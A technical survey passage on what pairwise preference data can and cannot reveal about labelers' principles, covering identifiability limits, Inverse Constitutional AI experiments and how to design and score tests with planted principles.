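Correlation between traits can make estimates less accurate even when the traits don't always coincide. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) measures how well a set of comparisons covers the differences that matter. When a response's score is a weighted sum of its traits, this measure is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which shows how much the data vary along the combination of traits that varies least. In the example, that combination is source minus length. If each difference is coded as +1 or −1, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.2, compared with 1 for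 unrelated traits and 0 for traits that always coincide. The paper's upper bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to this eigenvalue, so it is five times as large here as it would be if sources and length were unrelated.

High accuracy on unseen comparisons does not rule out this problem, because the same correlations usually recur there. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) examined three benchmark tasks in which irrelevant features could stand in for the real goal. The learned rewards had high test accuracy, but systems trained to maximize them behaved poorly, even with large amounts of preference data.

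Statisticians call the existence of many good but different models the Rashomon effect. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) traces the term's use in modeling to the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 described sets of models with similar error rates. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this effect, several constitutions may explain a dataset equally well. Clifford and colleagues report that different discovery procedures can return constitutions that differ substantially in content but reconstruct the labels equally well.

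However, two constitutions can be equally accurate and still be distinguishable. If each matches 65% of the labels, they could disagree with each other on as many as 70% of the pairs. The labels would then contain plenty of evidence about how the two differ, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

Choices provide no evidence about the weight on a trait that never varies within a pair. If both responses in every pair cite a source, for example, the weight on sources could be 0 or 100 without changing any label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the general result that comparisons can identify only those aspects of a reward that affect differences between responses. This is why Movva and colleagues separate the preferences a dataset can measure from those it expresses. Researchers who can still collect data can look for pairs that differ on the undetermined traits,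 as the robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) does when it chooses which two movements to show a person.

Choices also don't determine the scale of the weights. Suppose a labeler prefers A with probability $\sigma(\beta(s_A - s_B))$, where a larger $\beta$ means fewer errors. Doubling every weight and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A method can therefore find that sources matter twice as much as length, but not that their weights are 2 and 1.

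If the labeler makes no errors, the choices don't identify even the ratio of the weights. A labeler who gives a source a weight of 2 and greater length a weight of 1 always chooses the sourced response when the two conflict, and so does a labeler with weights of 10 and 1. If both choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 1$, the first chooses the sourced response in 73% of these conflicts and the second in more than 99.9%. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that noisy comparisons can contain more information about a reward than perfect ones, because the frequency of errors shows how close two options are in value.

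The proof requires infinite data and errors of exactly the assumed form. A planted rule with a flat 5% error rate does not meet the second requirement, because it makes errors as often on pairs where one option is clearly better as on close ones. An experimenter therefore cannot use pairs labeled this way to test whether a method recovers weights.

When a model of choice is more flexible, choice data leave more of it undetermined. For example, if each response has its own level of noise, pairwise labels cannot determine both the average reward and its spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that two absolute judgments of each response can supply the missing information, by giving the probability that its value exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices cannot reveal whether the values of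 different options tend to rise and fall together, and uses choices among three options instead.

Finally, the labels may not show how the labeler combined her principles. Suppose three traits each favor either A or B. One labeler follows only the most important trait. Another gives the traits weights of 4, 2 and 1, in order of importance, and picks the response with the larger total. Since 4 is more than 2 + 1, the two labelers agree on every pair. If an experimenter planted the first rule and a method returned the second, no label would show that the method was wrong.

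### Preferences and errors

A labeler's choices depend on both what she wants and how well she acts on it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer cannot separate the two from behavior alone. They model a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behavior. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows $\pi$, what the person would do in every situation, must find a pair $(p, R)$ for which $p(R) = \pi$.

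For any behavior $\pi$ and any reward, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$ is enough to show this. In the sources example, a labeler who likes sources and chooses the sourced response 95% of the time produces the same distribution of labels as one who dislikes sources but chooses the response she likes less 95% of the time.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we cannot reject the perverse labeler as needlessly complicated if complexity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A programmer can turn the sensible description into the perverse one by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back, which adds almost nothing to the program's length. Some absurd descriptions, such as a person who wants nothing and simply behaves as observed, are close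 to the shortest possible.

They also conjecture, based on qualitative arguments, that any description people would find reasonable is more complex than these, because it must specify many particular human biases. The sign-reversal result does not depend on this conjecture, though it does assume a programming language in which reversing signs is easy.

The theorem casts doubt on claims about what labelers want, but not on claims about their behavior, such as the claim that responses with sources usually won. Inferring what labelers want requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, such as that people usually choose what they prefer. In a test with planted principles, the experimenter builds this assumption into the artificial labeler, so a method's success cannot show that the assumption holds for people.

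Ordinary inattention creates a more realistic version of the problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log odds of a choice as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the labeler would see after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much attention she pays, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as favoring a familiar format. Suppose labelers choose the more accurate of two answers 55% of the time, so the log odds are about 0.2, and there is no default tendency. They might pay full attention but see little difference in value ($\beta = 1$, $\Delta = 0.2$). Or they might value accuracy highly but rarely notice the error ($\beta = 0.1$, $\Delta = 2$). Xing proves that, without further assumptions, comparison labels cannot separate value, attention and default tendencies.

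Measurements other than choices can help identify principles. Xing found that response times in a dataset of perceptual judgments carried information, missing from single labels, about the size of the difference. Most preference datasets offer only the labels, so a small weight on accuracy may mean that labelers failed to check it.

### When no single score fits

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has one score for a given prompt. Pukdee and colleagues show that such scores can exist only if the odds of one response beating another equal the ratio of two positive numbers, one for each response. For example, if the odds are 2 to 1 that A beats B and 2 to 1 that B beats C, they must be 4 to 1 that A beats C.

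A very simple planted rule can violate this condition. Suppose three answers to the same prompt are compared under the rule "prefer the longer response", with a flat 5% error rate. The longest beats the middle one with odds of 19 to 1, as does the middle one against the shortest. The Bradley–Terry model then requires the longest to beat the shortest with odds of 361 to 1, or 99.7% of the time, but under the planted rule it wins only 95% of the time. A method that relies on the model may therefore fit these labels badly.

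Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such cases the model recovers the closest approximation that a single score per response allows. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and give more weight to pairs that appear more often. The recovered scores can therefore change when the mix of comparisons changes, even if the labelers' preferences stay the same.

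The test used two sets of simulated choices, one that followed the model and one that did not. Both sets had the same best-fitting scores, and with 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to them in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the model's assumptions held and 6.6 points when they did not. In the second case, more data had brought the learned scores closer to the best-fitting ones, but even those predicted the choices inaccurately.

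The approximation can reverse a ranking. Suppose labelers compare each pair of three responses 100 times. They choose A over B 53 times, A over C 53 times, and B over C 62 times. A wins both of its matchups. But when every pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by total wins, so it puts B, with 109, above A, with 106. Xing shows that uneven attention can cause such reversals, for example if B's advantage over C is much easier to see than A's advantage over C. In votes from Chatbot Arena, Xing found inconsistencies of this kind that were too large to be sampling noise, so no single score per language model could fully account for the votes.

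Pukdee and colleagues also warn against assuming the model when the winning response was made by editing the losing one, for example by adding a source. They guarantee that the model fits if winners and losers are generated independently for each prompt, but independence is not necessary. The model still fits if a separate artificial labeler judges the edited pairs and chooses according to Bradley–Terry scores, because the condition concerns the choice probabilities.

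### What forced choices leave out

In most datasets, labelers must choose a winner even when they cannot decide. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) argue that this erases the difference between indifference and inner conflict. Their model adds up a person's reasons for each option separately. If both totals are small, the person is indifferent, as when a runaway trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If both are large and similar, the person is conflicted, as when it will hit either their mother or 1,000 strangers. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the totals, so in both cases it predicts that the person is about equally likely to choose either option.

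People do seem to feel such conflict. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 participants each talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. They found that 18 of the 20 showed signs of indecision, such as hedging or saying outright that a choice was difficult.

Another simulation modeled indecisive people who, when forced to choose, flipped a coin, followed their single most important priority, or favored the candidate most like themselves. A learner that assumed choices followed the Bradley–Terry model misjudged the weights by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error. Its decisions lost at most 2.6% of the value at stake on average, but between 17% and 39% in the worst cases. A method can therefore predict most choices well and still be substantially wrong about the priorities behind them.

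The learner estimated the weights much more accurately when the simulated people could report indecision. At one intermediate level of indecision, the total error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014, on a scale where the maximum is 2. With forced choices it was 0.16, even though these simulated people answered exactly as the learner assumed. The gain could be smaller with real people, who may report indecision less accurately or use it to avoid effort.

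Some priorities cannot be expressed in a single comparison. Suppose a labeler wants half the heroes in a chatbot's stories to be women, and each pair contains two versions of a story that differ only in the hero's gender. Her choice should depend on the chatbot's other stories, which she cannot see. Flanigan and Si prove that, when the reasons on each side balance exactly, such a priority could have any weight from zero to almost the entire total without changing the person's answers. The proof assumes that the person gives every possible set of other decisions equal influence, but someone who had just read ten stories about men might answer differently.

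### Using plausible reasons to narrow the candidates

Still, people constantly infer each other's reasons and often agree. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Observers suppose that she wanted small classes, not a university that comes earlier in the alphabet, although her choice fits both explanations. Language models have learned a similar sense of which reasons are plausible, and a method can use it to choose between principles that fit the labels equally well.

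Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condense the reasons into ten dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. They used only these dimensions to learn each participant's preferences from 20 choices. The dimensions predicted held-out choices more accurately than ten random directions in the same embedding space, by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 points for films.

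These results show that a good restriction helps when data are scarce, but they are weaker evidence that the model found people's actual reasons. Principal component analysis, which uses no reasons, predicted film choices about as well, although it did worse on dilemmas. Explanations can also seem more plausible without predicting choices more accurately. When participants could confirm or remove the system's inferences about their taste in films, they preferred the resulting summaries, but their feedback did not make the predictions more accurate.

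The reply assumes that a few factors drive most choices, that the language model can name those factors, and that the labelers' real reasons are the ones the model rates as plausible. The last assumption is doubtful for the unintended biases that developers most want to find. If people chose an answer for its length, a language model might well say they chose it for its sources. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, relying on the model's plausibility ratings adds a normative assumption, which may be a good one but is not confirmed by the labels.

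### Scoring against the set of indistinguishable answers

Suppose again that the sourced response is longer in every pair. An experimenter plants the source rule in one dataset and the length rule in another, using the same pairs and error rate. The two datasets then have the same distribution of labels, so a method that returns "source" with probability $q$ on the first must do the same on the second. If the method returns only one principle, it finds the planted rule with probability $q$ in the first dataset and at most $1-q$ in the second, for an average of at most 50%.

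A method that always favors sources would score 100% on the first dataset and 0% on the second, although it learned the same thing from both. Requiring the exact planted principle would measure only whether the method's built-in expectations matched the experimenter's choice. The fair target is the whole set of principles that would have produced the same distribution of labels:

$$I(P) = \{\,Q : f(Q) = f(P)\,\}.$$

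An answer counts as recovered if it belongs to $I(P)$. If every source in a dataset is a web link, for example, "prefer the response with a link" deserves the same credit as "prefer the response that cites a source". Skalse and colleagues propose the same standard for reward learning. They would compare an algorithm with the best that any algorithm could do using the same source of data.

With a finite dataset, the experimenter also needs to know which rival rules make nearly the same choices as the planted rule. Before running any method, she can list plausible rivals, apply each to the pairs, and count how often it disagrees with the planted rule. If a length rule disagrees on only three of 30 pairs, she should either treat it as unresolved or add more pairs on which the two rules disagree. A method that returns only length has made a mistake if the rules disagree on 100 of 1,000 pairs.

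An explanation can be compatible with the data and still be unreliable for some uses. Under Skalse and colleagues' condition, data are guaranteed to be sufficient for a use only if every explanation compatible with them leads to the same result. When the sourced answer is always the longer one, a method that returns "source" describes the labels correctly, but the data give no evidence that sources, rather than length, were the reason for them. Someone who wants to predict choices between a short sourced answer and a long unsourced one needs to know which rule is right. To test a method for predicting such choices, the experimenter must include pairs for which the two rules predict different choices.

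## Building test data with planted principles

To plant a principle, an experimenter has to control both the response pairs and their labels. She can write new pairs in which the responses differ on the principle, relabel existing pairs, or reverse the labels that existing pairs already have.

Writing new pairs gives her the most control over how the responses differ, but the texts may be much simpler than real ones. Relabeling keeps real responses, though many pairs won't differ on the planted principle. Reversing labels takes the least work because nobody has to judge the responses again. But she still won't know why the original labelers chose as they did, only that the method's explanation should reverse.

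### Writing new pairs

Findeis and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write their three synthetic datasets. For the *orthogonal* set, they picked preferences that neither people nor models were supposed to share: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream. To make a pair for the first principle, they asked the model for a funny story about a person with a cat and another about a person with a dog. They then replaced both requests in the dataset with a neutral request for a story about a person and their pet. Each principle has ten pairs, 30 in total.

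The *aligned* set favors truthful, helpful and polite answers, also with ten pairs for each quality. Its untruthful answers give invented reasons why Paris is the capital of the US. Its unhelpful answers praise travel in general when the user has asked for a destination in the UK, and its impolite answers offer help grudgingly. The *unaligned* set contains the same pairs with the labels reversed.

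The experimenters ran Inverse Constitutional AI six times on each set, with GPT-3.5-Turbo in every role. They scored each constitution on the same 30 pairs the algorithm had used to find it. The table shows average agreement with the labels for the original algorithm and for versions with one part changed. The last row is for GPT-4o on reversed AlpacaEval labels, scored on unseen pairs.

| Dataset | No constitution | Full algorithm | One neutral prompt | Five pairs per prompt | No deduplication | No testing or filtering |
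|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 37.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 51.7% |
| Aligned | 100.0% | 92.2% | 89.4% | 98.3% | 93.9% | 69.4% |
| Unaligned | 0.0% | 84.4% | 62.8% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 31.1% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% | 65.9% | 72.1% | 70.0% | 40.8% |

The large gains on the orthogonal and unaligned sets show that the constitutions contained information about the labels. Many of the returned principles were close to the planted ones. One orthogonal constitution favored a cat as the pet and a citrus flavor, although the highest-scoring orthogonal constitution favored blue where the planted principle favored green.

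The scores don't show how many of the three principles the algorithm found. A judge given one planted principle and guessing at random on the other 20 pairs would score 66.7% on average, and one given two would score 83.3%. On the orthogonal set, constitutions averaged 52.2% with one principle, 75.0% with three, 86.7% with five and 90.0% with ten. The standard five-principle score is therefore about what a judge would get with one planted principle missing.

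The narrow range of topics is another problem. All ten truthfulness pairs are about which city is the US capital, and one unaligned constitution included a rule favoring incorrect details about the capital. This rule fits those ten labels as well as a general preference for false answers does. Only new questions could distinguish the two, and these tests had no held-out pairs. A reward model fine-tuned on the same 30 pairs reached 100% on all three sets, which Findeis and colleagues say probably overstates its ability on unseen data. They estimate that rerunning all the synthetic experiments would cost less than three dollars, so larger datasets would have been affordable.

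Removing testing and filtering was the only change to the algorithm that clearly lowered agreement on every dataset. The effect of using one neutral prompt is harder to judge. One of the two default prompts states that the selection was meant to find bad responses, which is true of the unaligned set and so reveals part of the answer. Without that hint, agreement on the unaligned set fell by 22 points, but the standard deviation across the six runs was 31 points, so the drop could be chance. GPT-4o lost only half a point on the reversed AlpacaEval labels.

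Skipping deduplication raised agreement on the aligned set and AlpacaEval and lowered it on the orthogonal set. The paper's discussion swaps the aligned and orthogonal results, but all of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) took 150 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and replaced only the winning response in each. GPT-4o produced the new winner by rewriting the text to follow one of five principles from Anthropic's original Constitutional AI paper. Each principle had 20 pairs for discovery and 10 held-out pairs.

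The original algorithm's constitution reproduced 92% of the held-out labels, and the constitutions from two improved versions reproduced 94% and 93%. With 50 pairs, a single pair accounts for two percentage points, so the test could not rank the methods. The three methods scored 71.2%, 73.8% and 76.2% on 500 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with no planted principles. The planted test was probably too easy to reveal such differences.

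An unrelated constitution, with rules such as preferring cats to dogs, still reproduced 62.5% of the planted labels. Henneking and Beger suspect that the judge tended to avoid the harmful losing responses even when told to follow only the rules. A more basic flaw in their design is that GPT-4o wrote every winner and none of the losers, so "prefer the response that GPT-4o wrote" fits all 150 labels. A method could explain every choice by describing GPT-4o's style and miss all five principles. An experimenter can avoid this by having one model rewrite both responses and making only one of them follow the principle.

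Planted labels also let Henneking and Beger check an intermediate step. Their second improved version looks for groups of three pairs that seem to differ in the same way and gives each group to the model that proposes principles. In each of the five highest-ranked groups, at least two of the three pairs had the same planted principle. One random group would do so about half the time, but five random groups would all do so only about 3% of the time. The grouping therefore seems to have detected some of the planted differences.

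### Relabeling existing pairs

Kostolansky (2024), in an MIT master's thesis also titled *Inverse Constitutional AI*, used a language model to relabel 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, half from the dataset's helpfulness part and half from its harmlessness part. The model chose the less harmful response in 5,000 of the pairs and the more helpful one in the other 5,000.

The thesis tested a method that turns each pair into an embedding, sorts the embeddings into clusters, and asks a language model for the principle behind each cluster. Pairs labeled by the same principle should have ended up together, but nearly every cluster was split about evenly between the principles, whether there were two clusters or 20. One type of embedding did partly separate the helpfulness pairs from the harmlessness pairs, which suggests that it captured the topics of the conversations rather than the reasons for the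 labels.

Kostolansky blames part of the failure on the data. The harmlessness principle often doesn't clearly favor either response to an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe. Even when both principles apply, they may favor the same response, so the label doesn't show which one the labeler used.

If both principles choose the same response in 70% of pairs, a perfect method could identify the principle behind the other 30% but would have to guess for the 70%. With half of those guesses right, it would be correct for 65% of all pairs. The thesis does not report how often its two principles agreed, so we can't tell from the even clusters alone whether the method was poor or the task was nearly impossible. The grouping by topic is better evidence against the method, particularly because it also appeared with the original human labels.

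The experimenter can avoid this ambiguity by applying every planted principle to every pair before she makes the dataset. She can then count the pairs on which the principles disagree and keep enough of them for the test. A program can judge traits such as length without error, but for traits such as kindness she needs people or a language model, whose mistakes become part of the data.

Unlike creating new pairs, relabeling lets the experimenter give the same responses several sets of labels, such as one that favors short answers and another that favors formal ones. If a method returns "select the clearer response" for both sets, that answer probably comes from the responses or from the method's own biases, since only the labels changed.

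### Reversing existing labels

Four people had judged each AlpacaEval pair, so Findeis and colleagues took the majority's choice, broke ties at random, and swapped winner and loser. In the 65-pair test described earlier, GPT-4o given a constitution agreed with the swapped labels 66% of the time on average, with runs ranging from 54% to 72%. With the same constitutions, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than guessing.

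They repeated the test with all 648 pairs, using half for discovery and half for scoring. GPT-4o's score rose from 33.8% to 61.5%, a smaller gain than in the earlier test, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's rose from 45.8% to 54.2%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score without a constitution was ten points higher than in the smaller test, which shows how much results on 65 pairs can depend on which pairs are used.

Reversing the labels changed the constitutions in the expected direction. The best constitution for the original labels favored detailed information, practical examples and even redundancy, while the best one for the reversed labels favored simpler, less engaging language and faulty logic. This is useful evidence that the method responds to the labels, because language models have strong priors about good answers, and a method that only reproduced those priors would return similar principles both times.

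The test is much less informative about a method that uses regression, such as the feature-based method of Movva and colleagues. Since $1-\sigma(x) = \sigma(-x)$, reversing every label changes the sign of every coefficient and leaves the accuracy the same, so such a method passes unless its code contains a mistake.

Reversing only some of the labels is more informative, because it plants a specific change. In AlpacaEval, the rule favoring numbered lists applied to 79 pairs and matched the label in 58 of them. If an experimenter reverses only those 79 labels, the response with a numbered list wins in only 21 of the pairs. A good method should then report a preference against numbered lists, and its other findings should change only where they overlap with that trait.

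Later work on constitutions has mostly used human choices. Findeis repeats the synthetic and reversed-label tests in his 2026 thesis, but Clifford and colleagues used three human datasets. In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) had language models with different personas debate the reasons for each choice. They tested the resulting principles on two benchmarks of creative preferences, MuCE-Pref and LiTBench. Better predictions on these benchmarks cannot confirm that the debates found the true reasons.

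### Planted answers in related tasks

Wojtowicz and colleagues planted numerical weights instead of sentences. They simulated 50 people who each cared strongly about a few dimensions and were indifferent to the rest. The simulated people made noisy Bradley–Terry choices, and after each new choice the researchers measured how well their estimator predicted the remaining ones. The simulation uses the same model of choice as the estimator, so it shows how many choices the estimator needs when its assumptions hold. It cannot show whether a language model would name the right dimensions, because the simulated people's preferences were defined on dimensions the system had already found.

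*PREF-XAI* (2026) also gives simulated users hidden weights, in this case on rules that explain a machine learning model's decisions. The experimenters could therefore check whether their method found each user's most important rules and ranked them correctly.

Benchmarks for scientific hypothesis generation come closer to the full task, because a system has to find a pattern in data and describe it. *DiscoveryBench* (2024) defines a hypothesis by its context, its variables and the relationship between them. One part of the benchmark comes from published research, and the other uses synthetic datasets with systematically varied hypotheses. Each question has one correct answer, which simplifies scoring but requires the designers to rule out rival explanations in advance.

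HypoBench is a 2025 benchmark with 194 datasets. According to *CrossTrace* (2026), the best model tested on it discovered only 38.8% of the hypotheses. That model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces OpenHypBench, which contains 351 planted mechanisms. Its designers kept the names, types and typical values of variables from real datasets but generated new observations with causes they chose. Each task has between 53 and 65 visible variables and at least a million observations. The designers argue that evaluation should do more than match answers to a fixed list, because a system may find something true that nobody listed.

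The mechanisms come in seven families, several of which have counterparts in preference data. In a non-monotone relationship, a labeler might prefer answers of about 200 words to much shorter or longer ones. In an interaction reversal, she might want short answers to factual questions but long answers to requests for stories. A Simpson's reversal could arise if she disliked tables but loved sources, and answers with tables usually cited sources. Answers with tables would then win more often than they lost, even though she disliked the tables themselves. None of the planted preference tests described above includes rules like these.

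*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) argues that controlled synthetic settings simplify real observations, and it builds its own tasks from scientific datasets. This objection is reasonable and applies to all such benchmarks, but keeping realistic variables, as OpenHypBench does, partly addresses it. Relabeling preference data helps in a similar way because it keeps the variety of real responses.

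### What a design should control

The three published sets of planted preference tests differ greatly in size, but they have some important omissions in common.

| Feature | Findeis and colleagues | Kostolansky | Henneking and Beger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted principles per dataset | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Pairs for discovery | 30 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Held-out pairs | None | None reported | 50 |
| Principles used for each label | 1 | 1 | 1 |
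| Errors added deliberately | None | None | None |
| Texts | GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote both responses | Existing responses | Existing loser, GPT-4o winner |

In all three tests, a single principle determined each label. No labeler had to weigh a source against a friendly tone, although human labelers often face such choices. The tests therefore can't show whether a method recovers the importance of each principle or the rule for combining them.

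The experimenter should vary the number of planted principles and let the method return at least that many. If she plants ten and the method returns only five, it will miss at least five. Allowing more principles in the constitution than she planted also shows what the method adds after it has found all the planted ones.

**Coverage.** A method may keep or drop a principle because of the share of pairs it applies to, whatever its accuracy. By default, Inverse Constitutional AI drops principles that apply to less than 10% of pairs, so it can't return a planted principle with 5% coverage, however strong its effect. The refined version by Clifford and colleagues has lower limits, usually 2% or 4%, and tests each candidate on up to 100 pairs. It checks a candidate's accuracy only after more than four applicable votes, so with a 2% limit, a candidate that applies to three of 100 pairs passes this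 filter whether it is right or wrong. Test data should include planted principles on both sides of such thresholds.

**Conflicts and the combination rule.** The planted principles must conflict on some pairs, or the labels will contain no evidence about which ones take priority. With weights of 2, 1.5 and 1, the two smaller principles together outweigh the largest, unlike with the weights of 4, 2 and 1 discussed earlier. Even error-free labels can then show whether the labeler adds up the weights or follows only the most important principle.

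The main version of the test data should include Bradley–Terry errors in the labels, because noise-free labels make the principles easier to discover than they are in human data and can also make their weights harder to recover. A second version with a flat error rate is useful because it tests a method under an assumption that may be wrong.

**Correlation with other traits.** The experimenter should include at least one decoy, a trait that often accompanies a planted principle but does not affect the labels. She also needs to measure the traits she did not intend to vary, particularly length. Adding a source or a table makes a response longer, so a careless design also plants a preference for length.

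**Sample size and held-out pairs.** The total number of pairs matters less than the number on which the planted principle and its closest rival disagree. One set of held-out pairs for scoring should resemble the discovery data, and another should break the correlation between the planted principle and its decoy. A constitution that depends on the decoy may do well on the first set but should do worse on the second.

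### A complete design in numbers

Suppose an experimenter wants to plant three principles: prefer the response that cites a source, prefer the one that contains a table, and prefer the one without a greeting. She uses bold type as a decoy. A program can detect all four traits, so she doesn't need a language model to make the labels.

She starts with 2,000 prompts and has one model write two plain responses to each. She then adds sources, tables, greetings and bold type according to a random schedule. When a trait is not supposed to differ within a pair, she gives it to both responses or to neither. Because the additions change the length, she makes more pairs than she needs and keeps a sample in which the response favored by each principle is longer half the time. Finally, she randomizes which response appears first.

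Let $s$ be 1 if only response A cites a source, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. Let $t$ and $g$ describe the table and the absence of a greeting in the same way. The program chooses A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(2s + 1.5t + g).$$

For example, if only A cites a source and only B has no greeting, A wins with probability $\sigma(2-1)$, or 73%. If A has both advantages and nothing else differs, the probability is $\sigma(2+1)$, or 95%.

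The discovery set has 1,000 pairs, and the three planted traits vary independently. The two responses differ in bold type in the same 600 pairs where they differ in sources, and in 80% of those pairs the response with sources is also the one with bold type. The table shows the expected results if an annotator identifies every trait correctly. Inverse Constitutional AI ranks principles by net votes, which are the correct votes minus the incorrect ones.

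| Preferred trait | Planted weight | Pairs that differ | Accuracy on those pairs | Net votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a source | 2 | 600 | 84.6% | 416 |
| Contains a table | 1.5 | 200 | 72.4% | 90 |
| Has no greeting | 1 | 500 | 65.4% | 154 |
| Uses bold type | 0 | 600 | 70.8% | 249 |

Bold type ranks second, although it had no effect on any label. A method that chose the top three by net votes would return bold type and leave out tables, which have the second-largest planted weight.

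The data contain enough evidence to avoid this mistake. In 120 pairs, one response has the source and the other has the bold type. The sourced response should win about 102 of these, so a regression that includes all four traits should give bold type a weight near zero. A dataset of 30 pairs instead of 1,000 would contain only three or four such pairs.

The combination rule can also be identified from the data. Among the pairs in which tables do not differ, there are about 120 where the response with the source is also the one without a greeting. In about another 120, the response with the source has a greeting and the other does not. The sourced response should win 95% of the time in the first group and 73% in the second. If the labeler ignored greetings whenever sources differed, the two rates would be equal. The expected gap of 22 points is about five times its standard error.

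The remaining 1,000 pairs are for scoring. In 500 of them, bold type accompanies sources as often as before. In the other 500, it appears equally often with and without sources, so a rule favoring bold type is right only half the time. A judge who knew the planted formula would match about 77% of the labels in either set, with a standard error of about two points. No method can do better on average, because the judge's errors are random and 16% of the pairs do not differ on any planted principle.

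The experimenter then makes three more versions of the same pairs. In the first, she halves all the weights, which lowers the highest expected score to about 67%, close to the agreement between human annotators on AlpacaEval. In the second, she reverses the signs of the weights, so that the labels favor greetings and penalize sources and tables. In the third, she sets every weight to zero, so that there is no principle to find. For each of the four versions, including the original, she draws the discovery labels 20 times and runs the method on every draw. These 80 runs show how often the method finds each planted principle and how often it reports bold type instead.

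## Scoring recovered principles against planted ones

A method will rarely return a planted principle word for word. If the experimenter planted "prefer the response that cites a source" and the method returns "select the response that backs up its claims", she has to decide whether that counts as recovery. She can compare the two principles' meanings, or apply both to new pairs of responses and compare the resulting choices.

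### Matching by meaning

The simplest approach is to have a person or a language model judge whether a recovered principle means the same thing as the planted one. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang et al., 2024) used this approach to score a method that describes groups of texts, on groups whose topics were already known. GPT-4 rated each returned description as similar in meaning to the true topic (1 point), related (0.5) or irrelevant (0).

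The "related" rating covered matches of very different quality. On a set of encyclopedia entries, GPT-4 gave 0.5 both to "sports" as a match for "athlete" and to "music" as a match for "artist". Zhong and colleagues then checked which texts each description picked out, using the F1 score, which is high only if a description covers most of the right texts and few wrong ones. "Sports" scored 0.98 and "music" 0.37.

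A finer scale does not necessarily help. *Unlocking Transparent Alignment Through Enhanced Inverse Constitutional AI for Principle Extraction* (Henneking and Beger, 2025), another version of the paper discussed earlier, used a language model to rate the similarity between planted and returned principles from 1 to 10. The original algorithm averaged 5.0, the paper's two improved versions averaged 5.0 and 5.4, and an unrelated constitution about cats and ice cream averaged 2.2. But the planted constitution scored only 5.8 when compared with itself.

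Henneking and Beger therefore treat 5.8 out of 10, the judge's score for a list compared with itself, as the maximum. This measure separates the unrelated constitution from the others more clearly than reconstruction accuracy did, since the unrelated one still reproduced 62.5% of the labels. However, a judge that scores identical lists this low is too unreliable to rank two methods that are 0.4 points apart. Henneking and Beger suggest that differences in sentence format confused the judge, but that would not explain a low score for an exact copy.

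Scoring each part of a principle separately may work better than rating overall similarity. *Agentics 2.0* (2026) explains that in the benchmark DiscoveryBench, a language model scores a hypothesis separately on its context, its variables and the relationship between them. For a principle, these would be the kind of prompt, the trait and the direction of the preference. "Prefer short answers to factual questions" and "prefer long answers to factual questions" differ by one word, so an overall similarity rating might be high, but a separate score for direction would show that the direction is wrong.

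### Matching by behavior

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) defines a description by how people apply it. Given two texts, "is longer in sentence length" returns 1 if most people think the first text has longer sentences, and 0 otherwise. A principle works in much the same way, except that it may not apply to some pairs. Under this approach, two principles match if they give the same results on new pairs.

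To measure this, the experimenter can code a vote for response A as +1, a vote for B as −1 and "not applicable" as 0. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the votes of the planted and returned principles on pair $i$, their cosine similarity is

$$S(P,Q) = \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2 \,\sum_i q_i^2}}.$$

The score is 1 if all the votes are the same and −1 if they are all opposite. Suppose the planted rule about sources applies to 600 of 1,000 fresh pairs. The returned rule "select the response that cites a scientific study" applies to 150 of those 600 and always agrees with the planted rule. The returned rule is right but too narrow, so its score is $150/\sqrt{600 \times 150} = 0.5$.

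This approach can mislead if the fresh pairs contain the same coincidences as the discovery data. If the response with sources is also the one with bold type in every pair, a rule about bold type gets a perfect score even though it means something different from a rule about sources. New pairs made like the US capital pairs from Findeis and colleagues would have the same problem, because they could not separate a rule about the capital from a general preference for false answers.

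The experimenter should compare the rules' votes on pairs where sources and bold type vary independently, but still credit either rule if the discovery data could not distinguish them.

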